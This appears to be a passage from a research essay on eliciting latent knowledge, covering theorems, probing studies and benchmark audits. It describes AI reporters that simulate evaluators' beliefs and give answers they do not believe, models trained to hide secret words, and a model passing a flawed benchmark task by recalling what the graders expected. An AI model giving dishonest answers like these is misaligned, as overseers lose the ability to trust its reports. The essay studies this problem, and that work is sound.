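In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalized this dispute mathematically. They represent the world as a causal influence diagram, a network of variables with arrows from causes to effects. Most of the variables are facts about the world, but one is the agent's answer and another is its training reward. The agent corresponds here to the predictor and reporter together. Arrows into the answer show what the agent can observe when it responds. The developers also observe only some of the variables, and the reward can depend only on those.

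An answer is honest if the agent, given what it observes, considers no other answer more probable. An agent is honest only if all its answers are honest in every situation. A "distribution" is a version of the world with some probabilities changed. For an agent that answers questions about the weather, examples include a warmer climate or a jammed wind gauge. An agent is robustly capable if it earns the highest possible expected reward under every distribution considered.

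An evaluator forms a best guess about the truth, then gives the agent a reward of 1 for that answer and 0 for any other. Friedl and colleagues call an agent that always gives the evaluator's best guess an evaluation simulator, and note that the evaluator need not be a person. It could be an engineer's first impression, or the same engineer's verdict after a day of testing. In the second case the evaluation simulator is a careful-human simulator, so the theorems apply to judgments made after testing as much as to first impressions.

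Theorem 5.1 covers evaluators that make mistakes in training. Besides several technical conditions, it requires that the mistakes be learnable: at least one training distribution must contain a question on which the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth, given what the agent can observe. If all these conditions hold, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and simulates the evaluator.

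- The diagram contains one decision and one reward.
- No single way of answering is best under every distribution.
- The answer affects the reward directly, and does not change anything else on which the reward depends.
- The result holds for almost all such environments, so there may be rare exceptions.

The last step of the proof, which shows that the agent does not believe its answer, also cites an earlier result. That result assumes that the agent's observations are enough to determine the true answer.

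Theorem 5.2 instead assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes on the training distributions but does make mistakes on at least one other possible distribution. The reward again follows the evaluator's best guess. For all the developers know, the training strategy could produce any agent that is robustly capable on the training distributions. Under these conditions, it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

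The proof compares the goal of giving the true answer with the goal of giving the evaluator's answer. The same behaviour is best for both goals in training, so an agent that pursues the second goal everywhere is as capable in training as an honest one. An indifferent strategy may produce such an agent. The two goals require different answers where the evaluator errs.

Both theorems assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, that each question clearly refers to one of those variables, and that the agent is never mistaken about what it observes. These assumptions already remove the difficulty of translating between unfamiliar concepts, so easy translation at human level would not alone be enough to avoid the theorems' conclusions.

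### The engineer and the code

Friedl and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent trained on a human engineer's labels to say whether code is correct. After training, the agent encounters adversarial code with failures too subtle for the engineer to detect. The figures below are invented to show how the theorems apply, on the assumption that the agent recognises every bug.

| 10,000 pieces of code | Engineer's mistakes | Honest agent agrees with engineer | Simulator agrees with engineer | Simulator is correct |
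|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training code, all labelled correctly | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Training code, one kind of bug always overlooked | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 | 9,950 |
| Ordinary code after training | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 | 9,800 |
| Code written to fool the engineer | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |

Training on the code in the second row illustrates Theorem 5.1. The honest agent loses 50 points for being right, so an agent that earns the maximum reward must copy the engineer's blind spot. Training on the code in the first row illustrates Theorem 5.2. The two agents earn the same reward, and the difference between them appears only on the code in the last two rows.

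If the engineer now spends a day on each piece of ordinary code, using tests and other tools, and finds 190 of the 200 bugs she had missed, a simulator of her new verdicts is correct on 9,990 pieces out of 10,000. It is still dishonest by the definition above, because it gives 10 answers that the agent does not believe. For most purposes, a user would hardly notice the difference between it and the honest agent.

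### How far the replies go

Theorem 5.1 sounds more alarming than Theorem 5.2, but much of its conclusion follows from the definition of the reward. An agent that maximizes a reward for agreeing with the evaluator will agree with the evaluator. Real training does not produce perfect agents, and it may not teach them a blind spot that affects only a handful of labels. Random slips also don't count as learnable mistakes. Even so, a small gap is no protection, because 50 predictable errors in 10,000 labels satisfy the theorem as well as 5,000 would. To avoid its conclusion, overseers have to find such errors and remove them from the training data. Checks are useful for this, and relying on them makes Theorem 5.2 relevant.

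That theorem shows only that training *may* produce a simulator. It doesn't give the probability of that outcome or estimate how often the simulator would be wrong. The theorem would hold whether 1 training run in 1,000 produced a simulator or 999 did. This seriously limits what anyone can conclude about a human-level model. It also means the theorem gives the defender no reason to expect a low probability.

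Friedl and colleagues define indifference partly by what the developers know, so the assumption can hold even though gradient descent surely favours some agents over others. If it favoured honest agents, they would be more common, but developers who did not know this would still have to allow for a simulator. To avoid the theorem's conclusion, developers need evidence about which agents training favours. According to the paper's abstract, no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty. The theorem is narrower, since it does not cover a strategy that developers know to favour honest agents.

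The most important reply is that when the gap is small, an honest agent and one that simulates the evaluator's beliefs give nearly the same answers, as the engineer's 9,990 correct verdicts illustrate. If the evaluator saw everything the agent sees and reasoned equally well, it would make no mistakes that the agent could foresee, and the two agents' answers would be identical. The theorems are consistent with this because they only classify agents as honest or dishonest, and an agent counts as dishonest whether it gives 10 dishonest answers or 10,000.

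But a small gap can still matter, as the last row of the code table shows. The 10 bugs that survive a day's testing make up 0.1% of ordinary code. Someone who knew what they had in common could write only code with such bugs, and the simulator would approve every piece. Friedl and colleagues count such a distribution among those on which an agent can fail, even if nobody would encounter it by chance. In the SmartVault, the search for plans whose footage looks good could produce such a distribution unintentionally. The small-gap reply is therefore strong for questions that arise in ordinary work, but weak where some process selects questions because the overseers would get them wrong.

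To do better, developers would need evidence that distinguishes an honest agent from a simulator when both give the same answers. As one possible source, Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to provide the training feedback.

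## A third view: look for the model's own beliefs inside it

A direct translator and a human simulator compute their answers differently even when they agree. A third view is that researchers can look for this difference inside the network, without needing a question on which the answers differ. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations (the numbers its layers compute when processing text) to detect a property such as whether a statement is true. The impossibility theorems concern feedback on behaviour, so they do not rule out this approach.

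Collin Burns defended this view. He thought human feedback would be enough only up to about human level, but argued that a method that uses no human labels might work equally well above and below that level. Success with a human-level model could then be evidence about a superhuman one. ARC's researchers think success with human feedback cannot provide such evidence.

### Contrast-consistent search

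Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, built such a method and called it contrast-consistent search. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. For the question "Are cats mammals?", the researchers write one text that ends in "Yes" and another that ends in "No", run both through a language model and record the activations. They then subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activation from every "No" text, so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word. The probe turns what remains into two probabilities, p⁺ that the "Yes" text is true and p⁻ that the "No" text is true. Training minimises the average over all questions of

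L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises probabilities that do not add up to 1. Without the second term, a probe could score perfectly by outputting 0.5 for everything.

| What the probe concludes | p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats are mammals | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Cats are not mammals | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
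| Both texts are true | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

The first two rows have the same loss, so the method finds a line between true and false but doesn't show which side is true. Burns and colleagues scored each probe with both possible labelings and kept the better result, so no probe could score below 50%. They also described a way to use compound statements to identify the true side without labels, but did not rely on it in their tests.

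Across ten datasets and five models, the probes were right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after a correction for their bias towards particular answers, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. In a test closer to the reporter problem, the researchers put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. The direct accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Burns and colleagues noted that correctly answered questions had a similar effect. The unfamiliar format may therefore have confused the model's output, so the result doesn't establish that the model was imitating errors while still knowing the right answers.

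### Other people's opinions are consistent too

Someone who believes that the diamond is safe also denies that it has gone, so a feature that represents what a person would say can achieve as low a loss as one that represents the truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the same holds for any yes-or-no property of the question. For instance, let h be 1 if the question contains the letter "z" and 0 otherwise, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Both terms of the loss are then zero. The theorem shows only that such a probe can exist. Which probe training finds depends on inductive bias, just as it does for the two reporters.

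In their experiments, training often found the wrong one. They gave Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. The prompt described her as an expert whose answers everyone copied. Contrast-consistent search and two other unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion but not the review's sentiment.

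In a subtler version, Alice gave no opinion on the final question, but earlier examples showed her misclassifying texts about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half the probes from contrast-consistent search repeated her wrong answers about companies and did well on every other topic. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values. The other unsupervised methods were mostly accurate in this version.

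The result comes close to finding a human simulator inside a network, but it has limits. A model fine-tuned to follow instructions showed the effect clearly only when Alice repeated herself several times. Farquhar and colleagues also pointed out that the probes in the first experiment might have detected whether two words in the prompt matched, rather than a representation of Alice's beliefs. An ordinary probe trained on correct labels worked well throughout. Those labels could separate the sentiment of a review from Alice's opinion, but labels that people produce cannot separate the truth from what those people believe, so the probe's success is less reassuring than it seems.

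### Burns's 50/50 test

Burns had expected a superhuman language model to represent both what a human would say and what it believed itself, and he thought his method might find either. But he guessed that there would be few of these "truth-like" features. Researchers could find one, search for another uncorrelated with it, and continue until they had a list. He usually imagined that one to three bits of information would then be enough to identify the model's belief, and thought that even needing ten bits, enough to distinguish 1,024 candidates, would probably not be very different.

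He proposed choosing between the two main candidates by asking questions that only the model can answer. On these questions, the feature for what a human would say should be near 0.5, while the feature for the model's own belief should be close to 0 or 1.

One reader objected that people are often confident when they are wrong, as the SmartVault's owner is about the memory reads. Burns replied that the researchers can choose questions on which people have no opinion. They could identify the belief feature using those questions, then use it to read the model's beliefs about the vault. This seems a good answer as long as the same feature represents the model's beliefs in both cases.

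Farquhar and colleagues doubted that the list would be short. A model can predict internet text better if it has features that represent the beliefs associated with different political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people. Some of these features would also pass Burns's test, since a believer in astrology has firm views on many questions that other people are undecided about.

The test has a different problem when the knowledge gap is small. Suppose researchers collect 1,000 questions on which people have no opinion. If the model knows the answers to 400 of them, its belief feature will give confident readings on those 400 and the human feature rarely will, so the difference will be obvious. If it knows four, both features will be near 0.5 on the other 996, and a few stray confident readings from an imperfect probe could hide the signal. If it knows none, the features may agree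 on every question. Burns's test therefore gains power as the gap grows and has almost no signal to detect when the model is at human level. The small-gap argument, by contrast, is strongest when the model knows nothing that people do not.

Because models' abilities are uneven, some tests are possible even now. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested a successor to Burns's method on guessing which of two blog posts a man had written, a task at which it described language models as strongly superhuman. Researchers know who wrote the posts, so they could run Burns's test on such questions and check the result. They would still have to show that the feature they found represented the model's beliefs in general and not just its ability to recognise authors. The paper also built a task in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better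 than guessing, because nothing in the model connected the sun with the quality of a poem.

Burns suspected that the models of 2022 represented something very roughly like what a human would say is true, "and that's it". If so, those models had no separate beliefs for a probe to find, and the accuracy of his probes showed only that they could find the representation a human simulator would use. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) raised the same possibility about later probes, arguing that they probably capture the overlap between widely accepted beliefs and facts because language models learn mainly by imitating human text.

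### Whether the truth is simpler to report

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the ARC report, thought that Burns overstated the importance of the choice between labelled and unlabelled data. If a network represents truth very simply, for instance as a single direction in its activations, then a reporter trained on labels with a penalty for complexity should find it too, because almost every way of cheating is more complicated. If truth is not simple to read, neither approach is likely to work. Christiano saw the core hypothesis as the claim that "report the truth" is simpler than "minimize loss", which means using everything the model knows to produce whatever answer the labels reward.

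He gave this hypothesis better than even odds, "at least for some time past human level". Burns gave his own version about 75–80%, but most of that probability covered cases in which people would first have to prompt the model suitably or adjust its training. Christiano worried most about models that do not learn from human language. A Go program may have superhuman knowledge of the game without representing whether an English sentence about a position is true.

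The two also read the 2022 results differently. Christiano was not surprised that a model would cleanly represent something close to what it was about to output, so he learned little from a probe that merely matched the model's own answers. For him, only the improvement over those answers was informative. Contrast-consistent search improved on them by four points, about a quarter of the gain from a probe trained on correct labels. He acknowledged that even this comparison is hard to interpret, because labels may also teach a probe what the task is.

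If Christiano's hypothesis is true, training would tend to produce a direct translator even if nobody checked a divergent case, and this might stay true for a while after models surpassed people. But the hypothesis is about relative complexity, which a single probe's accuracy does not measure.

### Models that err when they see a name

Burns and colleagues had no models that reliably gave answers contradicting the models' own knowledge. For *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made such models by fine-tuning eight language models on each of 12 datasets. The resulting 96 models answered correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and made a systematic error when it contained "Bob". On the addition questions with "Bob" in the prompt, the model accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it labels 23 + 45 = 78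 true and 23 + 45 = 68 false. Other errors resemble mistakes a hurried person might make, such as judging a review positive because it contains a positive word.

The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts, with correct labels, and applied them to Bob's. On Alice's prompts, a probe that tracks the right answer and one that tracks the model's coming output are equally accurate. On Bob's they separate. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one, so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers then calculated how much of the difference between untruthful and truthful contexts a probe recovered:

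share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score of a probe trained to give Bob's answers on Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is the score of a probe trained on correct answers to Alice's prompts. The best method, which used labels and pairs of "Yes" and "No" texts, recovered 89% of the gap between them. When the researchers trained it only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested it on the hardest quarter of Bob's, it recovered 75%. Its score in that test was 0.79, with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

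Probes worked best on the middle layers, because in later layers some began to follow the model's output. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% on the hard questions after training on Alice's easy ones. It recovered only 15% when trained on all the questions without labels, as Burns and colleagues had intended. Mallen and colleagues concluded that the method gained nothing from being unsupervised, though its probes were useful in that they seldom followed the model's output.

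They also tried to detect untrustworthy answers without recovering the right ones. They recorded the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the outputs on each new question departed from that pattern. The best version distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95, although they built it without any examples of Bob.

This result applies to human simulators only to the extent that they resemble Bob. In both cases the network may contain the right answer while a learned rule produces a plausible wrong one. But the probes were trained on correct labels even for the questions that Bob gets wrong, so a probe that tracked Bob's opinion would have done badly in training. Labels based on overseers' own judgments cannot rule out a human simulator this way. The quirky models show that a probe can separate the truth from a model's output,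 which is easier than separating the truth from human belief.

Bob is also an easy case because his rules are much simpler than human reasoning, his name shows when they apply, and fine-tuning added them late, usually through a small change to the weights. When fine-tuning could change all the weights, the best method's recovery on hard questions fell from 76% to 69%, excluding the largest model. A human simulator also has no equivalent of Alice, a setting in which people know that it is reporting what the model believes.

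### Probes since 2025

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) comes closer to comparing truth with human belief. It trained one probe to recognise true statements and another to distinguish falsehoods that people of a past era believed from falsehoods they did not. The directions the two probes found were nearly perpendicular, which suggests that a model can represent what a group of people believes separately from what is true. The experiment works because the model knows much more than people of that era did, and people today know where that era was wrong. It can't show whether the model also separates the truth from what people believe today. The paper warned that its truth probe might track how coherent or likely a statement is.

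Researchers also disagree about whether models have a general representation of truth. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that, in three small language models, probes trained on one task widely failed on others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) replied that models have both general and specialised truth directions, since a single probe trained on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics together performed well on all of them. How well a probe generalises also depends on the layer it reads. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple statements in layers 4 to 10 were almost perfect on similar statements but got nearly every negated one backwards, while the same kind of probe in the middle layers handled negation well.

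This affects the small-gap argument because overseers would train a probe on questions they can label, then use it on the rest. A probe that is nearly perfect on labelled questions may still have learned something that means the opposite on unlabelled ones.

The problem Farquhar and colleagues identified has also persisted. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested unsupervised methods alongside methods that learn from easy labelled questions. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, the answers from all but one of the methods matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. If human opinion is similarly more prominent in a model than the model's own belief, these methods would probably find human opinion instead.

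Beliefs that a model does not express seem even harder to read. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) trained ten probes to predict, just before a model began its reasoning, whether it would produce a marker linked to its awareness of being evaluated. The best probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four benchmarks, and on two of them its result was consistent with chance.

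### Asking another model to read the activations

Activation oracles resemble the reporter in the original problem more closely than probes do, because they can answer any question in ordinary language, while a probe answers one fixed question. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a copy of a language model to take another model's activations as part of its input. They inserted the activations at placeholder positions in a prompt and added a question such as "Is this statement true?" They trained on about a million examples of three kinds: answering questions about a model's hidden instructions, yes-or-no classification, and predicting the words before or after a passage from that passage's activations alone.

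They then asked the oracles about information that other models held but the prompts did not state openly. One test came from *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), in which a model was trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. In a later suite of 20 such models, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the network. When a model was following a secret instruction it had received in code, the oracle was right 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. The third test used models that had been taught facts about 100 fictional people. Given activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name, the oracle correctly answered about 14% of questions on the open models and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. The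 open models could answer over 80% when asked directly.

The secret words and the facts about fictional people came from fine-tuning and appeared nowhere in the prompts, so the oracle could not have inferred them from the text. This is evidence that it read something inside the model, but its accuracy is still low for an overseer who has to decide whether to trust an answer about the vault. Karvonen and colleagues warned that their oracles are often wrong and answer even when they have little information, because they were not trained to express uncertainty. They also noted that ordinary training changes a model in many more ways than their narrow fine-tuning did.

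An oracle can simulate a human too. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) described text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the original text from the activations and answers the question from that text alone. This is close to what a human simulator does with the vault's footage. The strategy would score well on a human-level model, where the text is usually enough to answer the question. The paper proposed better training conversations and activations from several layers at once as a partial remedy, and predicted that the largest gains would come from a better unsupervised training task.

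*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examined another weakness, that fine-tuned oracles can develop blind spots for particular concepts. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a second persona inside the model, on the grounds that a model may explain its own computations better than an outside reader can. This persona still has to learn from examples that people can label.

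### Varying the evaluator in training

Evaluation-conditioned training is meant to separate truth from human judgment without examining the network's internals. Each training prompt describes the evaluator, and Harris and colleagues hope that the model will therefore learn an evaluator's faults as facts about that evaluator. When people later describe an ideal evaluator, the model may draw on knowledge that no actual evaluator rewarded.

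In their larger experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a language model on politically slanted texts, each with a label such as "strong progressive" or "moderate conservative", and then asked it for unbiased ones. Its responses were even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% after training without labels and 49.4% when the labels were shuffled. The model had scored 82.0% before this training, so the method prevented a little under half of the drop caused by training without labels. The scores came from an automated grader in the same family as the model that had written the training texts, so the team treated them as showing only the direction of the effect.

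In both experiments the model could already do what the ideal evaluator wanted, because it had seen many correct sums and balanced articles. The scheme resembles the proposal to tag each answer with the overseer who gave it, and is open to the same objection. Neither experiment included a question that no person could answer, so they don't show whether the model would answer such a question with its own belief or with its prediction of what an extremely careful human would say.

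## How often the two reporters disagree at human level

Researchers cannot yet read a model's beliefs from its activations reliably enough to tell which reporter they have. The small-gap argument therefore still depends on its second premise, that the direct translator and the human simulator rarely disagree when the model is roughly at human level. Similar test scores for the model and humans do not establish this premise, because how often the reporters disagree also depends on how much the model's errors overlap with human errors.

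### Similar scores, different mistakes

Suppose the predictor answers 92% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and the overseers answer 90% correctly. If both sides are wrong on a share x of the questions, the reporters disagree on

d = (8% − x) + (10% − x) = 18% − 2x

The scores alone allow x to be anything from 0 to 8%.

| How the errors fall | Both wrong | Only the predictor right | Only the overseers right | Reporters disagree |
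|---|---|---|---|---|
| The predictor's errors are all among the overseers' | 8% | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| The errors are independent | 0.8% | 9.2% | 7.2% | 16.4% |
| The errors never coincide | 0% | 10% | 8% | 18% |

On 10,000 questions, the same two scores are compatible with 200 disagreements or 1,800. The knowledge gap, in the third column, varies from 2% to 10% and equals the difference between the scores only in the first row. The second premise therefore requires nested knowledge, meaning that the predictor knows nearly everything the overseers know and a little more.

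Independent errors produce almost as much disagreement as errors that never coincide, because two answerers who are usually right will seldom be wrong together by chance. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency, which other researchers had devised to compare image classifiers with people. It first calculates how often two independent answerers with accuracies a₁ and a₂ would both be right or both be wrong:

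c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

For accuracies of 92% and 90%, this is 0.828 + 0.008 = 0.836. Error consistency compares the observed agreement, c_obs, with this figure:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

The reporters disagree on a fraction 1 − c_obs of yes-or-no questions, which equals (1 − k) × 16.4% in this example. The value of k ranges from 0 if their errors are independent to 0.88, the highest value these accuracies allow, if their errors are fully nested. With a k of 0.5, which would be a substantial overlap, the reporters still disagree on 8.2% of questions.

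Multiple-choice questions add more disagreement because two wrong answers can differ. Suppose the predictor errs only on questions the overseers also get wrong, and each side picks at random from three wrong options. They will then choose different options on two-thirds of the questions they both miss, which raises total disagreement from 2% to about 7.3%. These extra disagreements do not widen the knowledge gap, since both answers are wrong.

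### How far errors overlap

Much of the research on overlapping errors compares language models with one another. Goel and colleagues extended error consistency to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the probabilities that models assign to each option. They applied it to 130 models on two collections of multiple-choice questions, comparing each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after the adjustment for chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. Two models with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed.

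A weaker model can know things that a stronger one does not, even when the two tend to make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The best model answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so on about 8% of the questions another model was right where the best one was wrong. Some of those right answers were probably lucky guesses, since each question had 15 attempts. But if the best model were the predictor and the others its overseers, the overseers would still know some things that the predictor did not.

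Overlap also varies by subject. *Feedback Friction* (2025) compared three models from Meta's Llama family. Of the questions that at least one model missed, all three missed 35.7% in a mathematics competition, 6.9% in a set of difficult science questions and 0.7% in five-digit multiplication. The first figure comes from only 14 questions, but the contrast suggests that overlap in one subject is a poor guide to overlap in another.

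Another experiment by Goel and colleagues more closely resembles the relation between a predictor and its overseers. They paired small models with larger ones, as in the *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* experiments, and averaged the results over 12 pairs and 15 tasks. The small models were right 79.2% of the time, and the large ones, after training on correct answers, were right 86.3% of the time. The researchers estimated that a large model that could also use whatever only its supervisor knew would be right at most 89.2% of the time. These figures imply that only the small model was right on 2.9% of questions and only the large one on 10.0%, so the two disagreed on at least 12.9%. If the large model had been right whenever the small one was, they would have disagreed on 7.1%. If their errors had been independent, the average accuracies imply disagreement on about 29%, or somewhat less if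 some tasks were harder for both models. The models' knowledge therefore overlapped a good deal, but they still disagreed almost twice as often as they would have if the large model had known everything the small one did.

People's errors may overlap less than models' errors do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range among human forecasters. Low correlation among people limits how closely a model can match them individually. If the errors of any two people in a large crowd correlate at 0.3, no human's or model's errors can have an average correlation with the members' errors above about 0.55, the square root of 0.3. If a model's mistakes were nearly all ones that one overseer also makes, the same would not be true for most of the other overseers.

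### Comparing models with people directly

Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a small, direct comparison between people and AI models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, runs FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics problems. It invited about forty strong mathematics students and subject experts to a competition, divided them into eight teams and gave each team four and a half hours and internet access to solve 23 problems. OpenAI's o4-mini, a model from 2025, solved five (22%), and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same five. The average team solved 19%, and the teams together solved eight (35%). Each problem that o4-mini solved was also solved by at least one team.

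If the eight teams together count as the overseers, the knowledge gap on these problems is zero, and the model and the overseers differ on three of the 23 problems, or 13%. This is good evidence of nesting within a pool of people, though the pool had eight attempts at each problem and the model had one. Nesting within a single team is a stronger claim. A team that solved four problems might have differed from o4-mini on anywhere from one to nine problems.

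The choice of problems also made a small gap more likely. Epoch AI believed that models had far broader knowledge than any mathematician, so it chose problems that needed little background or suited the participants' own fields. This made sense for comparing reasoning, but it excluded many questions where a model's knowledge would exceed that of its overseers.

Other studies compare the kinds of mistakes people and models make. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that, in everyday reasoning, rewording a problem, sometimes by a single word, could affect people's and models' answers in similar ways. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) found a similar mix of error categories in people and models, though the order of items affected models' answers less strongly and less consistently. Both results make it more plausible that models and people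 share errors, but they don't establish that knowledge is nested, because two answerers can be equally prone to a kind of mistake and still make it on different questions.

Models also fail on questions that people find easy. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave models a sentence about someone who stirred coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea "because it got full of ink". Most of the models answered that "it" referred to the pen rather than the coffee. When asked which of two events came second, several models named the first more than 85% of the time. These models were available in January 2025, and newer ones may no longer make these mistakes. Each mistake still adds to the share of questions that only the overseers get right, which has to be almost zero if knowledge is nested.

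In practice, overseers may rely on an AI assistant that resembles the predictor, and their errors will then probably come to resemble the predictor's. The two reporters will disagree less often, as the second premise requires, but partly because both repeat the same mistakes. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives a mathematical version of this problem for several supervisors who each estimate a number. The differences between their estimates reflect only the errors they do not share. If three supervisors answer 10, 11 and 12, their disagreement is the same whether the truth is 11 or 21. A low rate of disagreement is therefore evidence of accuracy only if the two sides err for different reasons.

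The same uncertainty arises when several models agree on an answer that differs from the official one. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) examined 46 graduate-level science questions and found six on which four models from two companies all disagreed with the official answer. On one, the official answer was B and all four models chose D. The models might share a misconception, or the question's writers might have made a mistake.

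### When the answer key is wrong

Audits of answer keys provide real cases where people settled on an answer and later found it was wrong. They are useful here because the original answers often came from experts who had more time to think than many overseers would.

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, using automated tests to accept or reject each fix. To prepare it, OpenAI had three expert engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept the 500 that seemed sound. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 of those problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported.

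The audit found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems, or about 82. The most common flaw was a test that required a detail missing from the problem description, such as a particular function name, and so rejected working fixes. Even if all the other problems were sound, roughly one in six of the full 500 would be flawed. The 138 were selected because o3 had failed them, which made them the most likely to be flawed, so there is no basis for applying the 59.4% rate to the whole set, which would give 297.

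Even so, GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, passed 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only" that the problem did not specify, and the model recalled it in its reasoning from the software's release notes. The model passed this task by knowing what the graders expected, as a human simulator would, though it relied on memory rather than predicting human judgment.

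FrontierMath's problems also came from experts, who checked them before use. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that tests of GPT-5.2 revealed faults in two problems that the model should have received credit for solving. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, which people would then check. The corrected version came out the following month. It addressed errors in 42% of the original 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

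Vendrow and colleagues looked for faulty test questions by giving several models questions from 15 older tests and inspecting every question where at least one model's answer differed from the key. On most of the tests, more than half of the models' apparent failures came from faulty questions or answers. In one question, someone has 14 bags of cookies and is asked how many bags they have, but the answer in the key is 2. The researchers noted that their count was a lower bound, because this method misses a bad question if every model gives the answer in the key.

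In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) audited MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, without relying on models' answers. Fourteen experts checked 100 randomly chosen questions from each of its 57 subjects, looking up the original source where they could. The researchers estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors, though the rate in virology was 57%.

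| Test | What the auditors examined | Did models help pick out the errors? | Share with flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 problems that o3 did not consistently solve | Yes | 59.4% of those examined |
| FrontierMath | The full set, with AI assistance | Yes | 42% |
| Fifteen older tests | Questions that at least one model missed | Yes | Over half of apparent model failures, on most tests |
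| MMLU | 100 random questions per subject | No | An estimated 6.49% |

These figures don't measure how often the two reporters would disagree. Auditors who start from a model's failures will find a higher error rate than they would in a random sample, but they will miss questions where the model gives the same wrong answer as the answer key. FrontierMath's review covered the whole set, but its problems are much harder than most questions overseers would ask. The MMLU sample was random within each subject, but MMLU itself is not a random sample of the questions people want answered.

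If the MMLU answer key stands for the overseers' judgment, they are wrong only on faulty questions, so the knowledge gap between them and the predictor is at most about 6.5% of questions. The real gap against this key would be smaller because some faults are unclear questions, which the ELK problem excludes, and others arose when software split one answer into two, which is not a mistake in human judgment. But overseers answering without the source material would make many mistakes that the key does not contain.

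An average error rate can hide subjects where the answer key is much less reliable. The key gave the wrong answer to 33% of the sampled virology questions, and many of these errors seem to have come from a fault in copying questions from a textbook. An overseer who trusted the key would be wrong on a small share of questions overall but on about a third of those in virology.

### Rare on average, common after selection

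The questions that matter most are not a random sample either, because a search like the SmartVault's picks out plans that look good. Suppose the overseers recognise every good plan, but one plan in 1,000 looks good to them when the predictor knows it is bad. The two reporters then disagree on only 0.1% of all plans.

Let b be the share of plans that look good but are bad, and t the share that are truly good. Among the plans that the overseers rate as good, the bad ones make up

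b / (b + t)

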